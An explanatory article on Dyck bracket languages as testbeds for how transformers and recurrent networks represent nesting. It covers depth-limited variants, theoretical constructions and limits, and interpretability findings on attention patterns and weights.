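# Dyck languages as testbeds for how transformers represent hierarchical structure

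## Bracket languages and why researchers train networks on them

A Dyck language, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is a set of strings made only of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and the pairs nest without crossing. The string `( [ ] )` belongs to such a language, but `( [ ) ]`, which has the same brackets in a different order, does not because its pairs cross. Nested brackets are common in arithmetic and program code, and theorists of grammar use Dyck languages as a simple model of how clauses sit inside other clauses.

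Transformers, the networks behind current large language models, handle nested sentences and nested code well, but they learn how to do this in training rather than following a procedure someone wrote. It is hard to say what a network should keep track of when processing English text, but for bracket strings a few lines of code can compute it, such as which brackets are still open. Researchers therefore train small transformers on bracket strings and compare what they find inside the networks with this known answer.

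### The grammar and the stack

Write k for the number of bracket types. Dyck-k is the set of all correctly nested strings over k types, with no limit on how deep the nesting goes. A short grammar produces exactly these strings:

- X → ε
- X → (ᵢ X )ᵢ X, for each type i from 1 to k

Here ε stands for the empty string, so an X can either vanish or become a matched pair with one X inside and another after it. To get `( [ ] )`, the first X becomes `( X ) X`, the inner X becomes `[ X ] X`, and the remaining X's vanish. The grammar never produces crossed pairs because it adds both brackets of a pair in the same step.

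A program can check whether a string is in Dyck-k using a stack, which is a list that it changes only at one end. The program reads the string from left to right and pushes each opening bracket onto the stack. At each closing bracket, it pops the last item off and compares the two types. The string is in Dyck-k if the types always match, the program never has to pop from an empty stack, and the stack is empty at the end. For example, `( [ ) ]` fails at the third symbol, where the program reads `)` but pops `[`.

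Two quantities come up constantly in this research. Depth is the number of brackets opened and not yet closed, which is the height of the stack, or the count of opening brackets so far minus the count of closing ones. The stack top is the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed, and it fixes which closing bracket is legal next. For `( [ ] )` the procedure runs like this:

| Position | Symbol | Action | Stack afterwards | Depth | Legal next |
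|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | push | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` |
| 2 | `[` | push | `( [` | 2 | `(` `[` `]` |
| 3 | `]` | pop `[`, types agree | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` |
| 4 | `)` | pop `(`, types agree | empty | 0 | `(` `[` or end |

The prefix `( [ ]`, with two bracket types and a depth limit of 3, is the running example in the sections that follow. It is tiny, but the difficulty is already there. The latest opening bracket is `[`, yet `]` would be wrong, since that bracket has its partner. The right closing bracket depends on the `(` two positions back, and it would still depend on that `(` if a thousand matched pairs stood in between. (With a single bracket type none of this matters, and a program can get by with a counter.)

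### Why these languages stand for nesting in general

Each rule of a context-free grammar rewrites a single symbol, regardless of the symbols around it. These grammars are a basic tool for describing the syntax of programming languages and, roughly, of human languages. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1959 that every context-free language can be produced from a Dyck language by keeping only the bracket strings that pass a check a finite-state machine can do, then replacing each bracket with a fixed, possibly empty, piece of text. Roos (2025) published a computer-checked proof in *Chomsky-Schützenberger Representation Theorem*.

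Kanazawa (2010) describes the theorem as an easy consequence of the fact that a grammar's strings can be read off the leaves of its parse trees. A tree can be written as a bracket string by opening a bracket on entering each node and closing it on leaving. The finite-state check that the brackets fit the grammar's rules then only requires examining the first bracket, the last bracket and each pair of neighbours.

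Neither the check nor the replacement has memory that can grow, so the Dyck language accounts for any unbounded memory a context-free language needs. This is why Dyck-k became the standard model of nesting. The theorem does not cover learning, however. A network that has learned Dyck-k would still have to learn the check and the replacement before it could handle any other language.

### The case for a depth limit, and its price

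Brackets in a Dyck-k string can nest to any depth, but nesting in human speech is limited. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced Dyck-(k,D), the set of Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds D.

The linguistic argument is about centre-embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another. *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* (Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "The cart the horse the man bought pulled broke". A reader has to remember the cart, the horse and the man until their verbs arrive in reverse order (the man bought, the horse pulled, the cart broke), which is the pattern `( [ { } ] )`. Readers don't have to do this when clauses pile up at one end of a sentence.

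Nesting is usually shallow in practice. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine cases of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. The maximum degree in writing was three, and speech had practically no multiple centre-embedding. None of the cases had the structure of the cart sentence, in which each noun is the object of the clause that follows it. Schuler, AbdelRahman and colleagues (2010), in *Broad-Coverage Parsing Using Human-Like Memory Constraints*, counted how many memory slots a parser needs to hold unfinished phrases. Three slots were enough for 99.53% of the sentences in a corpus of transcribed conversation and 97.66% of those in *Wall Street Journal* text without punctuation. No sentence in either needed more than five, and the few that needed five led Schuler and colleagues to suggest that the human limit may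 be soft. The number of slots is not quite the same as bracket depth, because this parser merges unfinished phrases where it can.

*On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) seems to point the other way. It reports no sharp cut-off in how deeply clauses embed in parsed Wikipedia and news text from 17 languages. But it does not separate centre-embedding from embedding at the end of a sentence, as in "she likes cars that run fast", where the outer clause is complete before the embedded one begins. The result counts against a hard limit on embedding in general, but it barely changes the evidence on centre-embedding, which is very rare beyond three levels, though perhaps not impossible.

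Limiting the depth to D makes every Dyck-(k,D) a regular language, which puts it in the simplest class of Chomsky's hierarchy. With two bracket types and D = 3, for example, there are 15 possible stacks of open brackets: one empty, two of height one, four of height two and eight of height three. A machine with one state for each stack, plus one for strings that already contain an error, can check Dyck-(2,3). A network that gets this language perfectly right may have learned the equivalent of a 15-row table, so success on Dyck-(k,D) is no evidence of unbounded recursion.

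Success on a depth-limited Dyck language can still be evidence that a model has learned something more compact than a table of stacks. With k bracket types and a maximum depth of D, the number of possible stacks is 1 + k + k² + … + k^D, which grows very fast. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained their basic models on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10), which has nearly eleven trillion possible stacks. A model that then does well on new strings has to handle stacks that were not in its training data. Because only depth is limited, strings and the gaps between matching brackets can still be arbitrarily long, so the language retains long-range dependencies.

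### What counts as success

Recognition means judging a complete string: the network outputs 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. Generation means predicting the next symbol well enough to give probability only to legal continuations. The second notion needs some care, since a network's output function (the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities) never assigns exactly zero. Hewitt and colleagues handle this with a threshold. A model p generates a language L if, for some ε > 0,

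L = { w₁…wₙ : p(wₜ | w₁…wₜ₋₁) ≥ ε for every t }.

The threshold applies to each symbol rather than to the whole string because even a legal string's probability shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. After `( [ ]`, a model that generates Dyck-(2,3) must give a probability of at least ε to each of `(`, `[` and `)`, and less than ε to `]` and to the end of the string.

In most experiments, researchers train networks for generation because language models learn by next-symbol prediction, but they usually report closing accuracy, which is how often the model picks the right closing bracket at positions where one comes next. They focus on closing brackets because opening brackets are random. In the training data for *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an opening bracket follows with a fixed probability wherever both opening and closing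 brackets are legal, and its type is drawn uniformly. If that probability is one half, a perfect model at `( [ ]` assigns 25% to `(`, 25% to `[` and 50% to `)`. Its misses on opening brackets would only reflect the randomness of the data, whereas at most one type of closing bracket is legal at any position. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, call closing brackets "the major challenge" of the task. Sharma and colleagues go further and score only pairs whose brackets are at least ten positions apart.

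Closing accuracy, however, is a weaker standard than generation. A model could score 100% and still assign probability to opening a fourth nested bracket where the limit is three, or to ending the string too early. Scores also depend on the number of bracket types, since random guessing among the closing brackets is right 50% of the time with two types and 5% of the time with twenty.

### The parts of a transformer

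A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the string. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. The vector starts as an embedding of the symbol combined with a positional encoding, which marks the symbol's position in the string. Some models learn a separate encoding for each position; others use sine and cosine values, or the position divided by a fixed number.

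Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at position i, taken as a dot product with the key at position j, gives a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

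The head's output at position i is the average of the values vⱼ, weighted by αᵢⱼ. These weights form the attention pattern. The causal mask sets the scores of all positions after i to minus infinity, so the sum includes only positions up to i. Without the mask, the model could get the answer directly from the next position.

If an attention head at position 3 of `( [ ]` assigns scores of 4, 0 and 0 to positions 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the head copies almost nothing but the value stored at `(`. This attention is stack-like because the position attends almost only to the top of the stack, and the model needs that bracket's type to predict `)`.

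The second part of a layer is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. It can compute non-linear functions that a weighted average cannot, for instance turning "the stack top is `(`" into a high score for `)`. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the result to a standard size, which keeps the centered vector's direction but discards its length. Several proofs about bracket languages depend on this step. After the last layer, a final map and a softmax turn the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next symbol. Many bracket experiments use just two layers with one head each.

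### Probes, interventions and a known answer

Researchers often use four tools in this work. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that they fit to predict a quantity such as depth from the network's internal vectors. Ablation removes a component, or a direction in the residual stream, to see whether behaviour changes. Attention knockout masks the score between one position and one earlier position before the softmax, which cuts only that link. Activation patching copies internal vectors from a run on an intact string into a run on a corrupted one, to see whether this restores the original answer.

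For the last of these, suppose a researcher changes `( [ ]` to `[ [ ]`, so that the correct next closing bracket changes from `)` to `]`. The researcher then takes the position-3 vector just after the second layer's attention in the original run and copies it into the same place in the changed run. If the network predicts `)` again, information about the first bracket had reached position 3 by that point.

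A probe can show that information is present, but only the other three methods can show whether the network uses it, because they change the running model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a similar shift in language model research, from examining attention weights to ablating heads, prompted by findings that large weights are not a reliable sign of importance.

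Brackets make all of these tools easier to judge. At position 3 of the running example the depth is 1, the stack top is `(`, and it lies two positions back. A program can produce such values for every position of every string, so a probe that reads depth 2 there is simply wrong, and so is the claim that a head follows the stack if its weight falls on `[`. (Sharma and colleagues use "distance" for something slightly different, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs, but that too has an exact value.)

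Depth is less clearly defined in English. Schuler and colleagues' three-slot figure for newspaper text was 93.28% with punctuation and 97.66% without it, largely because of how the annotators attached commas. A probe for depth in English depends on choices like that one. Wen and colleagues, who call Dyck a "useful sandbox", also see a mathematical advantage in it, since the set of networks that solve the task is easier to characterize than it would be for natural language.

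Exact values alone do not identify the algorithm a network uses. It could predict `)` by keeping something like a stack, by computing the depth and looking for the latest opening bracket at that depth, or by cancelling matched pairs from the inside outwards. All three methods give the same answer on every legal prefix, so researchers cannot use closing accuracy to tell them apart.

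## Which networks can handle nested brackets: proofs and training runs

Theorists have proved that several kinds of network can handle nested brackets, mostly by specifying weights that do so. Each proof describes a method that a trained network might be using and gives the memory, layers and numerical precision that method needs. Hewitt and colleagues introduced the depth limit for such a proof about recurrent networks, the usual language models before transformers. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed-size vector, the hidden state, which must hold everything the network will need later.

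### A stack inside a hidden state

In the construction by Hewitt and colleagues, the hidden state is a row of D slots, each of which can hold one open bracket. In a simple RNN, the most basic recurrent design, the top of the stack is always in the first slot. The network pushes a bracket by shifting the contents of every slot down by one and writing the new bracket into the first slot, and it pops a bracket by shifting everything up by one. Each shift is a multiplication by a fixed matrix, but a simple RNN has only one such matrix, so the construction doubles the space to hold two copies of the stack. At every step, the network computes one copy as if for a push and the other as if for a pop, and the incoming symbol adds a large negative number to the copy that doesn't apply, which sets it to zero.

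An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it writes, keeps and reads out, doesn't need the second copy. It stores the bottom of the stack in slot 1. On `( [ ]`, it writes `(` into slot 1 and `[` into slot 2, then clears slot 2 at `]`. Its output gate lets through only the last filled slot, which now holds `(`, so the network can give `)` a high probability.

A slot doesn't need a separate unit for each bracket type. The construction writes the type as a binary number and adds the same bits flipped. Without the flipped bits, a weighted sum could not reliably tell 101 from 111, because every 1 in the first number is also in the second. With some constant units added, each slot takes 3⌈log k⌉ − 1 units (logarithms here are to base 2), and the totals are:

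- simple RNN: 6D⌈log k⌉ − 2D units
- LSTM: 3D⌈log k⌉ − D units

The naive alternative is to give each possible stack its own units, about kᴰ⁺¹ in all. With k = 100,000 bracket types, comparable to the vocabulary of a language model, and a depth limit of D = 3, that would take 10²⁰ units, compared with 150 for the LSTM construction.

A short counting argument shows that no recurrent network can do much better, however it updates its state. A hidden state with h units of p bits each can take at most 2ʰᵖ values. There are kᴰ different stacks of height D, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so no two of them can share a hidden state. Therefore 2ʰᵖ ≥ kᴰ, or h ≥ D log k / p. In the example, the hidden state needs at least 50 bits in total.

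Hewitt and colleagues then trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives on languages with 2, 8, 32 and 128 bracket types and depth limits of 3 and 5, and tested them on strings up to twice as long as any in training. After 20 million symbols of training data, the error on closing brackets was below 10⁻⁴ in every setting. With 128 types and depth 5, there are more than 34 billion possible stacks. For 128 types, the training data covered under 1% of the possible stacks and only 31% of those that came up in the test, so the LSTMs had clearly not memorized a table of stacks. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that the networks had learned something stack-like, but they did not look inside them to check.

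### Hahn's limits on self-attention

A transformer reads many positions at once through a fixed number of layers, with no running state to update. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that this restricts what it can do with unbounded Dyck-k. The results differ between hard attention, where a head copies the vector at the single highest-scoring position, and soft attention, the usual softmax average.

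No hard-attention transformer can recognize legal bracket strings of unbounded depth, even with one bracket type. Hahn shows that, for any such transformer, some of the input symbols can be fixed so that they attract the heads' attention. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. In a long enough string, some free brackets therefore have no influence, and reversing one of them makes a legal string illegal without changing the output. The proof sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing ones, so that the free symbols in between still decide whether the string is legal. This makes the strings deeper as they get longer, so the proof does not apply to Dyck-(k,D).

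The result for soft attention is weaker. Replacing any one symbol except the last changes the network's final vector by at most a constant divided by the string's length n, because each symbol contributes only a small share of the averages. In a long prefix that, like `( [ ]`, ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open, changing the type of the open bracket changes which closing bracket is legal but barely changes the final vector. The network must therefore give `)` almost the same probability after both prefixes, and likewise for `]`. On average, its loss at such closing brackets is at least one bit higher than a perfect model's.

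This bound applies to cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving low probability to the right symbol, not to accuracy. A network could still give the right bracket a very slightly higher probability than the wrong one every time. Hahn explains that proving equally strong limits for soft attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

The soft-attention proof also assumes that no step of the network magnifies small differences by more than a constant factor. Layer normalization can break this assumption because it stretches very short vectors to a standard length. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) used layer normalization to bring cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero on two simpler languages with the same difficulty: bit strings with an odd number of 1s, and bit strings that start with a 1.

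### Cancelling pairs from the inside

Yao and colleagues constructed a hard-attention transformer with D + 1 layers that recognizes Dyck-(k,D), where nesting depth is limited to D, by cancelling matched pairs, innermost first. Each position keeps two extra bits, "matched" and "error". In every layer, one head finds the nearest unmatched bracket to the left and another finds the nearest to the right. The left head gives position j the score j/n − mⱼ, where mⱼ is 1 if the bracket there is already matched and 0 otherwise. The score favours later positions, but subtracting mⱼ puts every matched bracket below every unmatched one.

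The feed-forward network then compares each opening bracket with its right neighbour and each closing bracket with its left. If one opens and the other closes, the network cancels them when their types agree and marks an error when they don't. In `( [ ] )` the first layer cancels `[ ]`, and the second cancels the outer pair, which are now neighbours. In `( [ ) ]` the first layer finds `[` next to `)` and marks an error. After D layers every pair in a legal string has cancelled, and the last layer checks for errors and leftover brackets. A string nested more than D levels deep fails because its outermost pair hasn't yet cancelled.

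All pairs at the same stage cancel at once, so the number of layers depends on nesting depth, not string length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) applies a version for one bracket type and depth 2 to the string `(())(()())`. The first step removes the three innermost pairs, and the second removes the remaining two. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) extends the principle to a wider class of grammars without recursion. The number of layers again grows in proportion to the grammar's depth, with simple phrases in the lower layers and larger ones in the higher layers.

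### Counting depth, then matching it

The second construction by Yao and colleagues generates Dyck-(k,D) from left to right with only two layers, whatever the depth limit. The first layer computes the depth at each position, and the second finds the latest opening bracket at the same depth, which is the top of the stack.

To compute the depth, a head in the first layer attends equally to all positions so far and averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. At position i this gives dᵢ/i, where dᵢ is the depth. For `( [ ]` the result at position 3 is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Because of the division by i, the same depth gives different numbers at different positions. The feed-forward network corrects for this by forming the vector ((D + 2 − dᵢ)/i, dᵢ/i) and applying layer normalization. The vector's direction depends only on the depth, and i affects only its length, which normalization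 discards. With D = 3, depth 1 becomes (4, 1)/√17 and depth 2 becomes (3, 2)/√13.

Depth is now a direction, written **d**ᵢ, and the dot product of two such vectors is largest when the depths are equal. (With plain numbers, a head searching for depth 1 would give its highest score to the greatest depth instead.) The second layer scores each earlier position j, and position i itself, by

20D² (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ,

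where oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term rewards equal depth, the second favours later positions and the third favours opening brackets. For position 3 of `( [ ]`, with D = 3 and n = 4, the scores are:

| Position | Symbol | Depth | Depth term | j/n | Opening term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 180.0 | 0.25 | 2 | 182.3 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 169.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 172.0 |
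| 3 | `]` | 1 | 180.0 | 0.75 | 0 | 180.8 |

The head attends to the first bracket and copies its type. The second feed-forward network then allows `)`. It also allows any opening bracket, because the depth is still below 3.

Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network, but they treat the matching head itself as hard attention. An ordinary softmax over these three scores would put about 82% of the weight on `(` and nearly all the rest on `]`. It would do worse in a long string. After `( ) [`, both opening brackets are at depth 1 and their scores differ by only 2/n, so the softmax would split its weight almost evenly between `[`, the correct match, and `(`, which is already closed. Multiplying all the scores by a large number sharpens the softmax, and Yao and colleagues do this to adapt their first construction to soft attention, but the multiplier has to grow with the length of the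 string.

This transformer spreads the stack across positions, whereas a recurrent network stores it in one place. Each position holds its own bracket type and depth, and attention retrieves this information at later positions when needed. The transformer therefore needs a number of units per position proportional to log k, compared with D log k for a recurrent network, but it has to keep a vector for every earlier position.

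A version of the same construction generates Dyck-k without a depth limit. It avoids both of Hahn's limits because its first head averages over all positions, which hard attention cannot do, and its layer normalization can magnify differences by a factor that grows with n. But the network needs n as an input, and the gaps between depth vectors shrink as 1/n². Yao and colleagues warn that training may not find this solution.

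A program can recognize Dyck-(k,D) by counting alone, without matching individual brackets. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives such a program in C-RASP, a small formal language that theorists use to describe what transformers can compute. The program keeps separate counts of opening and closing brackets for every depth and bracket type. In `( [ ) ]`, the third symbol closes a round bracket at depth 2, where only a square one has opened, so the closing count for round brackets at that depth exceeds the opening count. The number of counters is proportional to kD, so the program works only for a fixed depth limit.

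### How trained transformers compare

Yao and colleagues also trained transformers, mainly on Dyck-(8,10). The training strings had up to 700 symbols, and the test strings had between 701 and 1,400. Each model had one to ten layers, with one attention head per layer. They compared three positional encodings, which were learned vectors, sines and cosines, and a single number equal to the position divided by 6,000.

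On strings of the training lengths, models with any of the three position encodings reached near-perfect closing accuracy with two or more layers. On longer strings, only models that encoded position as a single number did. Training included no positions past 700, so the learned vectors for those positions were untrained, and the sine and cosine encodings for them were also new to the model, while the single number continues to increase with position.

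The same single-number encoding did worse than learned vectors on English. Yao and colleagues trained two RoBERTa-style models, which fill in missing words, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The validation loss was 1.55 with the single number and 1.31 with learned vectors. How well an encoding generalizes to longer bracket sequences is therefore a poor guide to how well it suits a language model.

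Two-layer transformers needed fewer units per layer than one-layer LSTMs to reach the same accuracy. On the longer Dyck-(8,10) strings, the transformer first passed 90% accuracy with 20 units per layer and the LSTM with 40. To pass 95%, the transformer needed 30 and the LSTM 50. In a wider comparison, with up to 128 bracket types, depth limits up to 15 and at most 50 units per layer, the transformers stayed above 94% on longer strings in every language, while the LSTMs fell below 80% on the three hardest.

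Yao and colleagues take this as confirming the transformer's memory advantage, but the theory does not fully explain the LSTMs' failure. For 128 types and depth 15, the construction by Hewitt and colleagues uses 300 units, far more than the LSTMs' 50. But their lower bound is 105 bits, which 50 units could hold at three bits each. An LSTM of this size may therefore be able to represent the language and still fail to learn it. Counting units also leaves out the vectors that the transformer keeps for all earlier positions.

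### Precision, width and position

Both transformer constructions by Yao and colleagues need numerical precision that grows with log n, the number of bits needed to give each of n positions a different label. For strings of 1,400 symbols, that is 11 bits. Yao and colleagues also prove that hard-attention networks need this precision even when brackets nest at most two deep. With too little precision, a few well-chosen bracket pairs can make every attention head focus on them, much as in Hahn's proof, and the network then misses errors elsewhere in the string.

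A second layer matters too. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved that a one-layer transformer needs a width that grows almost in proportion to string length to recognize even Dyck-(2,2). Their argument imagines two people, one holding the symbols at odd positions and the other those at even positions. In `( ) [ ] ( )`, one of them has all the opening brackets and the other all the closing ones, so they have to compare types pair by pair. In general they must exchange at least N − 1 bits to decide whether a string of N symbols is legal. But if a one-layer transformer could decide it, each person could compute a share of every attention average, and they would only have to exchange these shares. This gives

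width × heads ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log N)),

where p is the number of bits per value. A recurrent network escapes the argument because it reads from left to right, and at most two open brackets have to cross any cut in the string.

In training runs, one-layer transformers of width 256 recognized Dyck-(2,2) almost perfectly up to length 100 but struggled with longer strings. Two-layer transformers and LSTMs of width 64 handled strings up to length 400. These results are consistent with the theorem, but the theorem cannot explain them, because at length 400 and 64-bit precision its bound only requires width times heads to be at least 2. For a single head of width 256, the bound takes effect at around 60,000 symbols. Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that at such precision their limits apply only to very long strings.

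Hayakawa and Sato (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, constructed two transformers without positional encodings: a three-layer one that generates unbounded Dyck-k and a five-layer one that recognizes it, each with width proportional to log k. Both transformers rely on the causal mask and a special symbol at the start of the string. The start symbol's share of the attention shrinks as more symbols arrive, and the generator's first layer turns this share into a measure of position. The generator's other two layers count depth and match it, as in the construction by Yao and colleagues.

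Without a start symbol, such a network computes the same average after `(` as after `( ( (`, so it cannot distinguish the two depths. For generation without a start symbol, Hayakawa and Sato therefore cover only strings whose first two symbols differ. More seriously, all their proofs assume infinite-precision numbers, and they leave open whether the constructions would still work with the rounding in real hardware.

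Their experiments with eight bracket types nevertheless suggest that leaving out positional encodings works better on longer strings. Models with encodings were more accurate up to length 700, the limit in training, but their accuracy dropped sharply between 700 and 840, while models without encodings lost little. The start symbol made no noticeable difference. Work beyond brackets partly supports this result. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains that left-to-right transformers with more than one layer can distinguish word orders without encodings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that encoding absolute position works less well on richer context-free grammars than encoding the distance between positions. The single number that generalized so well for Yao and colleagues is also an absolute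 encoding, however, so such encodings are not always harmful.

### From existence to learning

An existence proof shows that some setting of the weights solves the task, but not that training will find a working setting. Chiang and Cholak found that training can fail to find one when the task is to recognize bit strings that start with a 1. A transformer can solve this task by attending to the first position, yet trained transformers could fail on longer strings until the researchers modified the attention.

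For Dyck-(k,D), training often finds a solution that works, but closing accuracy does not show which one. One reason for Yao and colleagues to favour their two-layer construction was that it predicts stack-like attention in the second layer, which Ebrahimi and colleagues had already reported in trained two-layer transformers.

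## What can be read from attention patterns and single weights

### Stack-like attention in trained networks

Stack-like attention is easy to spot in an attention plot because almost all the weight in each row falls on a single cell. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) reported it in transformers with two layers and four heads per layer, trained on strings of up to 50 symbols from Dyck-1 through Dyck-4. The networks had to predict the full set of legal next symbols at every position, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

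For each language, one network received a special start symbol before the first bracket and another did not. On Dyck-2 strings of 76 to 100 symbols, the network with the start symbol got 93% right and the one without it got 15%. The start symbol gives an attention head a position to attend to when no bracket is open.

In the study that introduced stack-like attention, Ebrahimi and colleagues called a network "compatible" on a string if, at every closing bracket that leaves another bracket open, at least one of the four heads gave its highest weight to the stack top. Networks with a start symbol were perfectly compatible at the lengths used in training, and on longer strings their compatibility and accuracy fell together. But the Dyck-2 network without a start symbol had close to perfect accuracy on strings of 40 to 50 symbols despite almost zero compatibility.

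### Why matched pairs have to cancel

Wen and colleagues worked out what the attention in a two-layer transformer must look like for the model to solve Dyck-(k,D). They assume a "minimal" first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Yao and colleagues' depth-counting layer can supply this information.

In the second layer, the attention head adds up a contribution from every position. For a bracket x, the contribution is

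u(x) = exp(score of x) × (value vector of x).

This leaves out the softmax's division. The division has no effect in the architecture that Wen and colleagues analyse, because layer normalization comes straight after attention and discards the length of the sum.

Take the prefix `( [ ]`, and let v be the sum at position 3. The network needs v to find out that the stack top is `(`. Now insert β more `[ ]` pairs, to get `( [ ] [ ] [ ] …`. The right closing bracket is still `)`. Every inserted pair has the same types and depths as the original one, so each adds the same vector s = u(`[`) + u(`]`), and after normalization the head's output is

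(v + βs) / ‖v + βs‖.

If s is not zero, this approaches s/‖s‖ as β grows, and the first bracket's contribution vanishes. The prefix `[ [ ]`, extended in the same way, approaches the same vector, although its next closing bracket is `]`. The feed-forward network cannot produce two different outputs for one input. A network that is correct at every length must therefore have s = 0, meaning the two brackets of a matched pair cancel. The proof resembles the pumping lemma for regular languages, which also relies on repeating part of a string.

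For the pair to cancel, its two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the attention weights must make up for any difference in their lengths. The value vectors don't depend on the query, so the ratio of the two weights can't either. In terms of scores, this gives the balance condition:

(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_q − e_q′) = 0

Here e is the output of the first layer, W_K and W_Q are the key and query matrices of the second, and q and q′ are any two closing brackets that supply the query. The condition must hold for every matched pair. It fixes the difference between a query's scores for an opening bracket and its partner, but not where the head puts most of its weight. A head can attend strongly to a pair that closed long ago, as long as the two brackets' contributions cancel.

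Wen and colleagues also prove a converse. If the balance condition holds and the first layer's outputs are linearly independent at each depth, then some value matrix and six-layer feed-forward network make the model's predictions perfect.

### A stack without an attention pattern

The balance condition holds trivially if the head gives every position the same score. Attention is then uniform, and the value vectors have to do all the work. In the construction by Wen and colleagues, each combination of bracket type and depth gets its own direction, and a closing bracket gets the negative of its partner's vector. For Dyck-(2,3) there are six directions. Write **r**₁ for a round pair whose opening bracket is at depth 1, and **s**₂ for a square pair whose opening bracket is at depth 2:

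| Prefix | Sum of the value vectors | Open brackets |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | **r**₁ | `(` |
| `( [` | **r**₁ + **s**₂ | `( [` |
| `( [ ]` | **r**₁ + **s**₂ − **s**₂ = **r**₁ | `(` |
| `( [ ] [ ]` | **r**₁ + **s**₂ − **s**₂ + **s**₂ − **s**₂ = **r**₁ | `(` |

The input also includes a start symbol, whose value vector is zero, so after `( [ ]` the head averages over four positions and outputs **r**₁/4. Layer normalization restores the vector's length. The residual stream encodes that the last symbol was a closing bracket and that the depth is 1. The feed-forward network uses this to identify **r**₁ among the directions for depth 1 and predict `)`. It would make the same prediction after a thousand more `[ ]` pairs.

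The summed values encode the whole stack of open brackets, not only the top one. The attention pattern is the same for every string of a given length, so nobody could tell from it that the network was processing brackets. The method is essentially the same as that of the C-RASP program for Dyck-(k,D), but it uses directions instead of counters.

The first layer can use uniform attention too, because if the string begins with a start symbol, counting depth only takes an average. Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these exceeded 99% accuracy.

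### Finite strings and single matrices

Perfect cancellation is only necessary for a network that is right at every length. For strings of length N, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version,

‖s‖ ≤ (C/N) P,

where P is the size of the head's summed output on a short reference prefix and C does not depend on N. A string of length N has room for about N/2 matched pairs, and what is left over from each pair adds up. The permitted imbalance per pair therefore shrinks as 1/N.

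The theorem requires the network's squared error to be smaller than a small constant times (q(1 − q)/k²)ᴺ, where q is the probability of an opening bracket, because the proof needs a correct prediction even on the rarest prefix. With two bracket types and q = 1/2, this factor is 16⁻ᴺ. For a depth limit of 4, the theorem applies from N = 33, where the factor is about 10⁻⁴⁰, far below the error of any ordinary training run. Trained networks should therefore approach the 1/N rule, but the theorem does not guarantee that they follow it.

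Wen and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, a large transformer with random weights can be made to closely approximate any given smaller one by setting some of its weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. If the smaller transformer has L layers, the larger one is wider and has 4L layers. In the proof, 2L of these layers imitate the smaller transformer, and the other 2L, which can go anywhere in the network, pass their input along almost unchanged.

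The large network can be pruned to match either of two small transformers that compute different things. For any weight matrix in the large network, both prunings can be chosen so that the matrix belongs to a pass-through layer and ends up with the same entries. Examining that matrix alone therefore can't distinguish the two pruned networks.

Two facts weaken this objection to reading weights. The matrix that the two networks share contributes nothing useful to either one, so a researcher who first checked which matrices matter would have no reason to pick it. The theorem also shows only that such pairs exist, not that training produces them.

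### What training produces

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and a width of 50 on strings from Dyck-(2,4) with fewer than 28 symbols. All the networks reached a closing accuracy of at least 97%. Some second-layer attention patterns looked stack-like, but most did not, and networks that differed only in their random initial weights often had quite different patterns.

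To measure this variation, they trained 40 networks of each design and compared their attention patterns on the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`. The variation between two patterns is the sum of the squared differences between their attention weights. It averaged 2.20 for networks that encoded position as a single number and 2.27 for networks without positional encodings, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It was only 0.24 for networks with a fixed minimal first layer and a one-hot embedding, which uses a separate unit for each combination of bracket type and depth.

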